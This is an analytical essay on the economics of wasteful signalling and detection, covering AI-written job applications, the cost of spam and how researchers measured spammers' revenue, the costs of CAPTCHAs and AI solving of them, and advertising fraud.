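Even when more testing improves accuracy, the provider's response can reduce the gain. In one version of the model, the provider aims for shorter letters as trials get longer, which draws more of the less able people into the pool. When the trial is nearly long enough to prove ability on its own, a little more testing improves accuracy by only about half as much as it would if the provider didn't respond. An employer who expects this will invest less in testing.

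Vaccari names *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), by Cetemen and Ozdenoren, as the closest earlier work. Both papers show that cheaper AI can raise the performance people need to stand out. In Vaccari's model, applicants have fixed ability and their letters are useless, so all their extra effort is wasted. Cetemen and Ozdenoren include the skills people build and the trade in what they produce, so extra effort can produce something of value. Jungbauer's *Better Applications, Worse Matching* (2026) concerns the other kind of loss, and shows how the allocation of talent can get worse even as applications improve.

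### Able people who write badly

So far, AI has helped less able people more than able ones. But some able people write badly, or in a second language, and AI may remove an obstacle unrelated to their ability. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as depending on the sender's expertise, their effort, some noise and the boost they get from AI. In this model, AI makes pitches more informative when it boosts experts more than others.

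In one illustration, expertise and noise contribute equally to the differences between pitches, so half the variation reflects expertise. AI then adds a boost with twice the variance of expertise. If the boost is uncorrelated with expertise, only a quarter of the variation reflects expertise. AI makes pitches more informative about expertise only if the correlation between the two exceeds about 0.44.

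In their experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged them. On average, AI helped non-experts slightly more than experts, and the judges' errors rose by 4% to 9%. The judges also wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, AI helped experts significantly more, and the judges became more accurate.

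The signalling example shows how large this benefit must be to outweigh the extra waste. Suppose the employer hires only people who prove their ability, and some able applicants write so badly that each unit costs them 5 by hand. Proof would cost them 125 for a reward of 100, so they don't apply. AI cuts their unit cost to 0.8, the same as for other able applicants. If they make up a quarter of able applicants, AI raises spending per 100 able applicants from 3,750 to 8,000 and brings in 25 people the employer would have missed, which is 170 in extra spending for each additional hire. If each hire is worth 100 to society, the same as to the applicant, AI produces a net gain only if bad writing had kept out more than 60% of able applicants.

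## What does spam cost, and has AI changed the bill?

A message is proof of good faith only if it costs the sender something, and an email costs almost nothing. Recipients therefore have little reason to trust a stranger's email, and email providers and readers have to separate spam from legitimate mail. The data on spam's costs are unusually good because computer scientists infiltrated the criminal networks that send it and counted their sales. Most of these measurements date from 2008 to 2012, before generative AI.

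### The $20 billion estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Rao and Reiley, economists then at Microsoft and Google. *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts the annual cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, made up of readers' time and the cost of filtering.

Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign blog, reconstructed the first part from the published article. Spammers sent 90 billion messages a day, and 1.2% reached an inbox. Each of those took a reader five seconds to deal with, and the reader's time was worth $25 an hour.

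90 billion × 1.2% × 365 = 394 billion messages a year

394 billion × 5 seconds = 548 million hours

548 million hours × $25 = $13.7 billion

The second part, $6.5 billion, covers filtering software, the staff who run it and the extra servers that spam requires. The two parts total $20.2 billion.

A freely available copy of the paper uses different inputs. It assumes 50 billion messages a day, of which 1.8% to 3% get through, making the readers' time worth $11.4 billion to $19 billion. Adding about $6 billion for filtering gives $17 billion to $25 billion, close to the $18 billion to $26 billion stated in that copy. The published "almost $20 billion" is near the lower end of this range. The two versions differ on how much spam there was, but their figures for how much reached people are fairly similar, at roughly a billion messages a day.

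It is less clear who bears these costs. The published abstract assigns them to Americans, but a passage quoted by Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, describes the total as worldwide. If the total covers only Americans, the calculation wrongly assumes that they receive all the world's spam, as Stop Junk Mail objected. If it is worldwide, $25 an hour overvalues most recipients' time. Either way, the $13.7 billion estimate is probably too high.

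Stop Junk Mail also objected to putting any price on a few seconds, calling it nonsense to assume that people would otherwise have spent them productively. The spam averages 4.4 messages a day for each of 244 million American internet users, and those messages take 22 seconds, valued at 15 cents. But 22 seconds a day adds up to more than two hours a year, and few people would give up two hours for nothing, so a lower price for the time is a better correction than a price of zero.

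The total understates the cost of spam in one respect. Rao and Reiley list important messages lost in the junk folder among the harms of spam, but neither part of the total includes them. That cost could be large if filters often catch job offers or invoices.

### How researchers measured spammers' revenue

Spammers don't publish accounts, so researchers found three ways to estimate their sales.

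The first was to take over part of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software. In 2008, CCIED's *Spamalytics* intercepted some of the commands passing through the Storm botnet and changed the links in its outgoing spam. The new links led to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy, where the researchers could count visitors. The recipients would have received the spam anyway, but they could not buy anything through the altered links.

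| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.5 million messages. The 28 orders averaged almost $100 and would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, according to Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*. The researchers believed they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. InternetNews' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reported that scaling up to the whole botnet gives revenue of about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running.

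Anderson and colleagues cite an annual figure of $3.5 million for Storm, or $9,500 every day of the year. At $7,000 a day, the total would be $2.6 million. The sample is also small, at 28 sales, and chance alone could easily have produced as few as 19 or as many as 40. The researchers counted visits to the purchase page, so they included people who might have changed their minds or had their cards declined.

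Renting a botnet to run this campaign would have lost money. Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) gives the retail price of spam as just under $80 per million messages, so sending 348 million messages would have cost about $28,000 and earned less than $3,000. Some observers suspected that Storm's owners had a stake in the pharmacies and so paid much less than the retail price.

The second method used a botnet's own records. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, studied Cutwail, which its operators rented to spammers. Its database recorded 87.7 billion messages sent in under a month in 2010, and the researchers estimated that the operators had made $1.7 million to $4.2 million since June 2009, according to Dark Reading. A passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* puts the recurring cost of maintaining the botnet, with about 121,000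 computers online each day, at only $1,500 to $15,000.

Spammers paid Cutwail out of what they expected to earn from customers, so adding Cutwail's income to the spammers' sales would count the same money twice.

The third method covers many sellers at once. Researchers noticed that each illicit pharmacy business numbered its orders in sequence. If a researcher places an order and receives number 5,000, then places another a week later and receives 5,700, other customers placed 699 orders in between. Anderson and colleagues report that this method revealed more than 82,000 orders a month across seven pharmacy businesses. Researchers later used leaked financial records from one of the businesses to correct for abandoned orders and declined cards, and put the average sale at $125. On that basis, the largest businesses together took in about $8 million a month in 2010. Anderson and colleagues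 assumed that these made up at least a third of the market, which gave a ceiling of $288 million a year.

That ceiling includes sales from manipulated search results as well as email. Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants who hired them took in about $200 million a year.

### A hundred dollars lost for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley's externality ratio of about 100:1 comes from dividing $20.2 billion in costs by $200 million in revenue. Their published text apparently also gives a higher revenue figure, since Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) and Hern both report about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67:1.

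Hern subtracts the revenue from the $20 billion cost and concludes that spam destroys $19.7 billion a year. But most of the revenue was payment for pills, and the $20 billion didn't include those payments. The customers generally got what they paid for. One group of researchers placed hundreds of orders, and all but a handful arrived.

Rao and Reiley compared spam with two other activities that harm bystanders. Driving, in Hern's summary, costs other people about 5 cents a mile and is worth about 60 cents, a ratio of roughly 0.08. Car theft costs society about $10 billion and earns thieves about $1 billion, a ratio of 10. But an earlier version of the comparison, described in Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), put the ratio for spam at only three times that for car theft, which implies about 33 for theft. The ranking of the three activities is therefore more reliable than the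 size of the gaps between their ratios.

The ratio also depends on whose revenue is counted. The botnet that earned its owners $2.7 million in 2010 sent a third of all spam that year. The world probably spent at least $1 billion on prevention, and a third of that divided by the botnet's earnings gives a ratio of at least 120, without counting readers' time. MIT Technology Review reports that the Grum botnet earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20% of the world's spam. A fifth of $20 billion is $4 billion, so its ratio would be more than 1,300.

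The botnet figures are higher because they leave out most of the people who were paid. In the pharmacy trade, according to Anderson and colleagues, 35% to 40% of sales revenue went to advertisers such as spammers, about 20% to suppliers and shipping, and 10% to 15% to payment processing. The businesses kept 10% to 20% after other costs. A ratio that uses only the botnet owners' earnings therefore makes the whole trade's gain look smaller than it was.

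### How far the estimate can move

The table changes one or two inputs at a time and holds revenue at $200 million. If revenue was $300 million, each ratio is a third lower.

| Assumption | Readers' time | Total cost | Externality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published inputs | $13.7 billion | $20.2 billion | 101 |
| Value of time, or share getting through, halved | $6.8 billion | $13.3 billion | 67 |
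| Both halved | $3.4 billion | $9.9 billion | 50 |
| Value of time, or share getting through, doubled | $27.4 billion | $33.9 billion | 169 |
| Both doubled | $54.8 billion | $61.3 billion | 306 |
| One second per message | $2.7 billion | $9.2 billion | 46 |

The last row comes from the economist Joshua Gans, who asked around and found that people took about one second to deal with a spam message, not five. Even at one second, the ratio stays well above Hern's figure for car theft, because the $6.5 billion for filtering doesn't depend on how long readers take.

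The share of spam that gets through is the weakest input. During the Storm experiment, the researchers sent the same pharmacy spam to test accounts. Gmail let about 7 messages in 100,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter in the researchers' department let in 0.131%, about a ninth of the 1.2% that Rao and Reiley assumed. One campaign from a notorious botnet is probably easier to block than average, so these rates may be too low for spam in general. But if 0.131% were typical, readers' time would cost only $1.5 billion.

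The filtering figure is uncertain too. Rao and Reiley took it from a market research firm, and Gans noted that it was about equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec, which sold many other products besides spam filters. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2005 report that put worldwide revenue from content filtering at $1.31 billion. With that figure and the 0.131% rate, the total falls to $2.8 billion and the ratio to 14, close to the ratio for car theft. At Gmail's much lower rate, readers' time would cost less than $100 million and the ratio would be about 7, below Hern's figure for car theft. Other estimates are much higher, including $50 billion for the cost of spam and $130 billion for its worldwide cost in 2009.

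### Does the contest formula fit?

In a Tullock contest, each side spends its prize times p(1 − p), and for spam the success rate p is 1.2%.

If getting every message through would earn spammers 83 times as much, their prize would be $16.7 billion, and the formula predicts that they would spend $198 million, or 99% of the $200 million they actually earned. This is roughly in line with the pharmacy accounts, where those businesses paid out 80% to 90% of their revenue. Some of these payments were profit for the spammers who received them, so the resources used up were worth less than the payments.

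For the detectors, the prize is the cost of reading all the spam, about $1.1 trillion a year. The formula predicts they would spend $13.5 billion on filtering, about twice the estimated $6.5 billion. Providers may spend too little because they pay for the filters, but users lose the time when spam gets through. The $1.1 trillion figure may also be too high. Gans argues that people would give up on email before losing $1 trillion to spam. A prize of about $550 billion would make the prediction match the spending estimate.

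Whatever the exact numbers, spammers' own spending is at most about 1% of the total cost of spam. Even if AI made every message free to write and send, the direct saving would barely change that total. Any large change would have to come from filtering, readers' time or the kinds of fraud people attempt.

### From pills to payments

Fraudsters had started to change their methods well before generative AI. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 update by Anderson, Clayton and others, found the same overall pattern as in 2012, with defence costing far more than criminals earned from the newer online crimes. But sales of patent-infringing drugs, the mainstay of the spam trade, had declined, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Business email compromise had grown. In this fraud, someone impersonates a supplier or senior manager and persuades an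 employee to send a payment to the wrong account.

*Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) gives the losses that victims reported to the FBI up to 2018. The FBI's later annual reports extend the series past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Year | Reported losses | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $226 million | 2,417 | $93,500 |
| 2018 | $1,298 million | 20,373 | $63,700 |
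| 2022 | $2,742 million | 21,832 | $125,600 |
| 2024 | $2,770 million | 21,442 | $129,200 |

Losses to this fraud rose twelvefold in the eight years before ChatGPT had any effect and by 1% in the two years after. Clayton predicted in 2019 that it would decline once accountants tightened their procedures, and that AI would "sound very scary" while the big money stayed in tax and welfare fraud. By 2024 losses had not declined, but AI had not caused a surge either. These figures cover only what victims report. Reported losses to investment scams did grow, doubling over the same two years from $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Many of those scams start on social media or messaging apps, and rising cryptocurrency prices may explain part of the increase.

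Most of the $20 billion cost of spam is labour, time and equipment that nobody gets back, whereas most of the $2.8 billion lost to business email compromise is transferred from victims to thieves. If criminals move from bulk spam to payment fraud, victims can therefore lose more money while society wastes less. To reach spam's externality ratio of 100, the payment fraud reported in 2024 would have to cause $277 billion a year in checks, lost time and other harm.

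### What AI has changed so far

AI now writes much of the spam. Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago analyzed messages that Barracuda's filters had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained a detector on messages from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and used it to look for AI text in later ones. By April 2025, they classified 51% of spam as AI-written, but only 14% of business email compromise.

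Those shares measure how spammers write, not how much they send or earn. A bulk spammer can use one text for millions of recipients, so writing was never a major expense. At Storm's sales rate and the retail price of $80 per million messages, sending enough spam to make one $100 sale cost about $1,000. Saving a few dollars on the text would not make that sale profitable. AI would have to get many more messages past the filters, or persuade many more readers, to make bulk spam much more profitable.

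Email providers also have AI, and were filtering spam with machine learning long before ChatGPT. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, more than 99.9% of the total. That leaves at most about 15 million a day in Gmail inboxes. If each takes five seconds to deal with and users' time is worth $25 an hour, they cost users about $190 million a year. Google can count only the spam it recognises, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach the billions in the 2012 estimate. The other half of the bill, filtering, is much harder to update because large providers treat it as part of the cost of running email.

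AI matters more when each message needs its own research. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by sending 101 volunteers phishing messages, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving up information. A generic message got 12% of recipients to click. Personalised messages produced entirely by AI got 54%, the same as messages written by human experts, but without the experts' labour. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones they tested.

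Most clicks do not lead to a loss. In the Storm experiment, only one visitor in 376 reached the purchase page, and a fraudster who wants a bank transfer has to get past colleagues, banks and payment controls. Because the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, their click rates may not carry over to a busy office.

The fall in cost could still change who is worth targeting. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a person spends $10 worth of time on each target, a success costs $10,000, so the fraudster ignores anyone with less than that to lose. If AI cuts the cost per target to 10 cents, the threshold falls to $100. The average victim of business email compromise lost far more than $10,000 even before AI, so such victims were already worth targeting. Cheaper research makes much more difference to households and small firms, which are also less likely to report a loss to the FBI.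 The flat totals up to 2024 are therefore evidence against a large rise in corporate fraud, but much weaker evidence against a rise in small thefts.

AI has probably changed the total cost of bulk spam very little. For targeted fraud, the extra waste would come mainly from honest people's precautions. Phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details takes perhaps five minutes, 60 times as long as deleting a spam message. If 100 million office workers each made ten such calls a year, their time would cost about $2.1 billion at $25 an hour, roughly a tenth of the 2012 estimate for spam.

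## What do CAPTCHAs cost, and who pays?

Spam filters work mostly out of sight, but CAPTCHAs interrupt the person being checked. A CAPTCHA is a short test on a website, such as typing distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for automated programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from posting comments, trying stolen passwords in bulk, or opening accounts, including email accounts for spammers who need thousands of them.

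With CAPTCHAs, the generator is whoever runs the bot, and the detector is the website. Honest visitors do most of the detector's work, because everyone has to take the test. A shop that checks refund claims pays its staff for every extra check, so it has a reason to limit them, but a website that adds a CAPTCHA uses its visitors' time and loses money only if they leave.

### Counting the hours

The best timings come from *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a study of Google's widely used CAPTCHA, reCAPTCHA, at the University of California, Irvine. For about 13 months, one of the university's schools put reCAPTCHA on the pages for creating accounts and recovering passwords. More than 3,600 people, mostly students, solved over 9,000 checks without knowing they were part of a study.

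The version participants saw begins with a box marked "I'm not a robot". Google either accepts the click or shows an image puzzle. Clicking the box took 1.85 seconds on average, and an image puzzle took 10.4 seconds. About four in five checks ended at the box, so the overall average was 3.53 seconds. In a survey afterwards, 40% of participants called the image puzzles annoying, while fewer than 10% said that about the box.

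Searles and colleagues then estimated the worldwide cost since 2009, assuming 100 million checks a day and a wage of $7.50 an hour.

| Version | Years | Seconds per check | Hours | Value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 5 | 9.8 | 497 million | $3.7 billion |
| Box and image puzzles | 9 | 3.53 | 322 million | $2.4 billion |
| Total | 14 | | 819 million | $6.1 billion |

Only the second row uses the Irvine timings. The 9.8 seconds for distorted text comes from earlier research, and that row makes up three-fifths of the total.

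The weakest input to the cost calculation is its assumption of 100 million reCAPTCHA checks a day for 14 years. The figure comes from a 2010 Google page that, according to the paper's introduction, gave the number of people who used reCAPTCHA each day. Searles and colleagues call it conservative, which is plausible because more than 13 million websites used reCAPTCHA in 2023, and 100 million checks a day would be fewer than eight for each site. Google could settle the question, but its lawyers refused the researchers' request for data.

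The timings are probably low for the general public, because students are quick and most of them were on or near the campus network. In an earlier study that Searles and colleagues use for comparison, 1,400 paid volunteers took 3.1 to 4.9 seconds on the box and 14 to 26 seconds on image puzzles. With the same four-to-one mix, the midpoints of those ranges average 7.2 seconds.

Cloudflare, a web security company that was promoting an alternative to CAPTCHAs, published a much higher estimate in 2021. It assumed that 4.6 billion internet users each saw a CAPTCHA every ten days and took 32 seconds to solve it. The table compares the three sets of inputs at the study's wage and at the $25 an hour used for spam.

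| Source of timing | Checks a day | Seconds per check | Yearly cost at $7.50 an hour | Yearly cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine | 100 million | 3.53 | $270 million | $890 million |
| Paid volunteers | 100 million | 7.2 | $550 million | $1.8 billion |
| Cloudflare | 460 million | 32 | $11 billion | $37 billion |

Part of the gap arises because the last row covers all CAPTCHAs and the others cover only reCAPTCHA. Cloudflare also assumes that every check takes 32 seconds, even those that end with a single click. The Irvine students took about a third of that time on image puzzles. With the Irvine inputs and time valued at $25 an hour, CAPTCHAs cost about a fifteenth of what Rao and Reiley's figures imply for reading and deleting spam.

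None of these totals includes people who give up. Irvine students needed their accounts, so they had no choice but to finish.

### Cookies and labels

Searles and colleagues also estimate what Google gained from reCAPTCHA. Their largest figure, $888 billion, is for tracking cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a browser from one visit to the next. They multiplied 329 billion checks by $2.70, an estimate of what one cookie earns over its lifetime.

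The $888 billion estimate counts the same cookie again every time its owner passes a check. If each of 100 million users had gone through ten cookies over the nine years, the total would be $2.7 billion. The estimate also implies almost $100 billion a year, while American spending on all such audience data was $22 billion in 2021. Even a correct figure would measure a transfer from advertisers to Google, not waste.

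The other gain is a real by-product. People who typed distorted words helped transcribe scanned text, and people who clicked on buses labelled photographs that can train image-recognition software. Searles and colleagues estimate that people gave 250 billion useful answers, worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion at the $35 to $129 per thousand that Google charged for labelling data. Since the net resource cost subtracts useful by-products, even the lower figure would mean that reCAPTCHA created more value than it burned.

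The price is too high for this work. Google's customers were buying labels made to order, whereas website visitors answer whatever appears. Part of each answer also serves only to test the visitor. In the distorted-text version, Google already knew one of the two words, so at most half the typing produced anything new. A better guide is the $1 to $3 per thousand that people charge to solve CAPTCHAs. At that price, 250 billion answers are worth $250 million to $750 million, or 4% to 12% of the $6.1 billion. New labels of everyday objects are worth less each year because AI models now recognise such objects reliably.

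### The price of a solution

CAPTCHA solving became a paid service because generators found it cheaper to hire people than to write software. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) traces the trade to a job advertisement reported in September 2006, which drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 the price had fallen to $1 per thousand, as services recruited workers where wages were lowest. Krebs on Security (2010) described one such service, which promised at least 80% accuracy and charged only for correct answers. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) gives a price of 70 cents to $1 per thousand, with workers in China, India, Pakistan and Vietnam.

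Prices have changed much less since then. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, found that five services charged $0.40 to $3.99 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Distorted text was the cheapest to have solved, and the most elaborate puzzles were the most expensive. Success rates reached 90% in most cases, and an image puzzle normally took 20 to 40 seconds. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, found prices of $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand at seven services.

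The one service in Jin and colleagues' study that published its wages paid $1 per thousand image puzzles. At the Irvine students' speed, a thousand puzzles take almost three hours, so a worker would earn about 35 cents an hour.

In 2010, software could rarely compete with human labour on price. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than labour at 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that automation was "a big waste of time". By 2023 the advantage had shifted to software. The cheapest service that Jin and colleagues tested advertised that it used only AI, and it passed most types of CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time.

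Nobody has measured the size of the whole CAPTCHA-solving market. Ousat and colleagues put it at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year, citing *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022). But that estimate covers everything people buy to open fake accounts in bulk, including phone numbers and internet addresses, and is based mostly on Chinese services. Gao and colleagues multiplied 310,000 new phone numbers a day by 2.5 accounts per number, then by the cost of opening an account.

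The estimate's inputs imply 283 million fake accounts a year. It uses a price of 0.15 to 30 cents per solved CAPTCHA, which puts annual spending on solving between $0.4 million and $85 million. The highest price in Ousat and colleagues' survey is half a cent, one-sixtieth of the 30-cent price. Using it lowers the upper end to $1.4 million. The estimate leaves out other uses of solved CAPTCHAs, such as trying stolen passwords and copying websites, so the true market is probably larger.

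### Honest users pay more than generators

If a user's time is worth $7.50 an hour, 3.53 seconds of it is worth 0.7 cents, and the time spent on an image puzzle is worth 2.2 cents. A generator typically pays 0.1 to 0.3 cents for a solution. The check therefore costs an honest visitor several times as much as it costs the person it is meant to stop.

The difference comes from wages, since a hired worker solves CAPTCHAs no faster than a student. The comparison with a wage of $7.50 an hour applies to users in rich countries. Where people earn 35 cents an hour, an honest user's time costs no more than a hired worker's.

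The totals are similarly unbalanced. If generators bought solutions to a tenth of the 100 million daily checks at $2 per thousand, they would spend about $7 million a year, while honest users would spend about $240 million worth of time a year on the rest.

CAPTCHAs could still be worthwhile if they prevent enough harm. Motoyama and colleagues propose judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of whatever it protects. A generator who expects to gain 5 cents from a fake account will pay 0.3 cents for a solution, so the CAPTCHA stops only people who expect to gain less than the price. When that price fell from $10 per thousand solutions to $1, CAPTCHAs stopped deterring anyone who could make between 0.1 and 1 cent per attempt, while honest users spent as much time on them as before.

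Suppose ten honest users solve a CAPTCHA for every attempt it deters. Together they lose 7.4 cents' worth of time. The deterred generator would have gained less than 0.3 cents, so the CAPTCHA is worthwhile only if the attempt would have done about 25 times as much harm as the generator stood to gain. Rao and Reiley's ratio of harm to gain for spam, 100, is high enough, but Hern's ratio of 10 for car theft is not. With one honest user per deterred attempt, the required ratio falls to 2.5. A CAPTCHA is therefore easiest to justify on pages that programs visit often and people rarely do.

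### What AI changes

A general-purpose AI model can attempt many kinds of puzzle, so a generator no longer needs a new program whenever a website changes its test. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds of puzzle and classed 11 as already broken, mainly those that involve recognising something. With GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, the expected cost per solved puzzle was less than 10 cents for these 11 kinds. Six kinds that needed exact positions, counting or careful matching cost 10 to 100 times as much. Wang and colleagues describe the cheaper group as solvable at human-like cost, but the price they use for human solvers, 0.5 to 2 cents, is well above what most services charge.

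The models improved quickly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models solved some older puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. It introduces 27 new kinds of puzzle that rely on movement, depth, memory or dragging objects on the screen. People passed these 98.8% of the time, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time.

The reported figures for total spending and success imply a cost of about 46 cents per solved puzzle for Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and about $390 for GPT-5.2. These estimates are rough because they rest on 14 and 8 successes, respectively. Both studies predate the models of late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

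Harder puzzles do little to stop a generator who hires people to solve them, because 31 seconds of work at 35 cents an hour costs 0.3 cents.

| Puzzle | Honest user's time at $7.50 an hour | Hired worker | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older image puzzle | 2.2 cents | 0.1 to 0.3 cents | Under 10 cents |
| New designs of 2026 | 6.5 cents | About 0.3 cents in wages | 46 cents to $390 |

The new designs make AI solving uneconomic for most purposes, but someone running a generator can still pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve one. If all 100 million daily checks used the new designs, honest users would spend 314 million hours a year on them, almost as many as the Irvine study attributes to nine years of checkboxes and image puzzles. The annual cost would rise from $270 million to about $2.4 billion.

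### Checks without puzzles

Many websites now use CAPTCHAs that show no puzzle. The latest form of reCAPTCHA instead gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 for how trustworthy it looks. Ousat and colleagues looked for four leading products on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. The scored reCAPTCHA made up 67% of these, and the version with checkboxes and image puzzles made up 25%. Puzzles may be more common than this suggests, because they often appear on sign-up and payment pages, which the researchers did not visit.

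If two-thirds of checks took no time, the $270 million would fall to about $90 million. Scoring also stopped paid solvers more often. All seven services passed every trial of the box and image version, but they passed the scored version only 23% of the time on average, and the best service passed 63% of the time. At $2 per thousand attempts, a 23% success rate raises the price of a pass from 0.2 cents to about 0.9 cents.

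That advantage may not last. In another experiment by Ousat and colleagues, under conditions favourable to the AI agents, every login an agent completed also passed the score, at no measurable extra cost per attempt.

Honest users still lose privacy, though this loss is harder to price. The score depends on information about the visitor, including cookies and account history. Searles and colleagues show that Google could profit from the tracking data reCAPTCHA's box collects, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that collecting it for advertising is the box's real purpose. The loss is the same whatever Google's motive. Someone who would pay a cent to avoid being tracked loses more from an invisible check than from the average visible one. Some sites avoid both tracking and visible puzzles by making the visitor's computer do a short calculation, which uses electricity instead of attention.

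Scoring also favours people with a long online history. Someone who blocks cookies, shares a computer or has just opened an account gives the software little data to judge by, and may get a low score without learning why. Only Google has the data to show how often that happens.

Identity checks cost generators more than CAPTCHAs do. Of 200 leading websites that Gao and colleagues examined, 84 sent a code by text message during registration, more than used any single kind of CAPTCHA. Getting past a text-message check cost a generator 1.5 to 15 cents. If the check takes an honest user 20 seconds, that time is worth about 4 cents, so the burden is shared far more evenly than with a CAPTCHA. But users have to hand over a phone number, and people without a phone can't register. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular device, which would make trust harder to transfer but could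 shut out people whose devices don't support the system.

Puzzles burden disabled people the most. For people who can't see the pictures, reCAPTCHA offers spoken words instead. Software passed that audio test 85% of the time as early as 2017, but a website that removes it to keep programs out also shuts out blind users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately, but their 98.8% pass rate doesn't show how disabled users would do on the new designs. Excluding even a few users could outweigh the time everyone spends on the check. If one user in 200 gives up on something worth $2 to them, the average loss is 1 cent per user, compared with 0.7 cents for the time spent.

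## How much does advertising fraud burn, as opposed to steal?

Websites that sell advertising also have to tell people from programs, because advertisers want to pay only for human viewers. The best-known estimates put advertisers' yearly losses to fraud at around $100 billion. Those estimates measure money transferred, and the resources used up are worth much less.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of eight people for ad fraud describes how the online advertising market works. Advertisers use demand-side platforms to bid for advertising space, and websites use supply-side platforms to auction it. Each auction takes place in the milliseconds between someone opening a page and the page appearing. The website usually earns money for each view or click, and every company between it and the advertiser takes a fee.

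### Fraud and worthless inventory

In the simplest fraud, bots load pages and imitate people watching the ads. The fraudster either owns the pages or sells the visits to other site owners, who may not know that the visitors are fake. In another fraud, the fraudster labels a blank page as part of a well-known newspaper's website, and advertisers bid for it at newspaper prices. Fraudsters also use phone apps. Digiday reports that the SlopAds scheme used 224 apps with more than 38 million downloads and sent out 2.3 billion requests for ads a day at its peak.

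Made-for-advertising sites are not fraudulent in this sense. Their owners crowd pages with ads and attract visitors with cheap links, but the visitors are people and the site's address is real. Advertisers get the views they paid for, though the ad space is worth little. The same applies to "AI slop", the trade's name for pages that AI produces in bulk to carry ads. These pages become fraudulent only if the owner sends bots to them or disguises the address.

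TAG, an advertising industry body, and two partners found that AI slop received 1.3% to 2.4% of the money spent through open-web ad auctions in early 2026. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of views on these pages were invalid, meaning they came from bots or other non-genuine traffic, compared with 0.32% on clean sites. Checks for bots can't catch a page whose visitors are human. Advertisers also paid more for good views on slop pages, at $7.08 per thousand compared with $6.15 elsewhere.

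### What the headline figures count

Juniper Research (2023), a consultancy, estimated that advertisers would lose $84.2 billion to fraud in 2023, or 22% of online ad spending, and $172.3 billion in 2028. Steady growth between those figures would put 2025 losses at about $112 billion. Spider Labs, which sells fraud detection, put them at $32.6 billion, less than a third as much, in *As AI Ad Buying Expands, Global Fraud Losses Hit $32.6 Billion* (2026). Fraudlogix, another seller of fraud detection, classed 20.64% of 105.7 billion ad views in 2025 as invalid, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Ad Fraud Drains Global Advertising Budgets and How to Fight Back* (2026).

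The dollar estimates measure a transfer from advertisers to fraudsters, so even an exact figure would not show how much fraud burns.

The estimates also look too high for large advertisers. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, uses matched records of individual ad views from the buying platforms and the companies that verify ads. In the first quarter of 2026, it covered 66 advertisers, who spent $160 million on 20.9 billion views.

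| Where each $100 went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Platform fees and data | $25.90 |
| Ads whose visibility the software could not measure | $16.20 |
| Ads that loaded where nobody could properly see them | $13.30 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | $1.10 |
| Invalid traffic | $0.20 |
| Ads that met every standard | $43.30 |

Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put invalid traffic at 0.1% for the following quarter. The $26.8 billion in wasted spending that ANA (2025) reported was therefore general inefficiency, not fraud.

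Three things could explain the hundredfold gap between 0.2% and 20%. The ANA's advertisers are large and volunteered for the study, and smaller companies without filters may well lose more. Fraudlogix counted views rather than dollars, and fake views can be cheap. The verification companies may also miss bots. But even if every ad with unmeasured visibility went to a bot, the ANA's total would be 16.4%, below Juniper Research's 22%.

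### Methbot and 3ve

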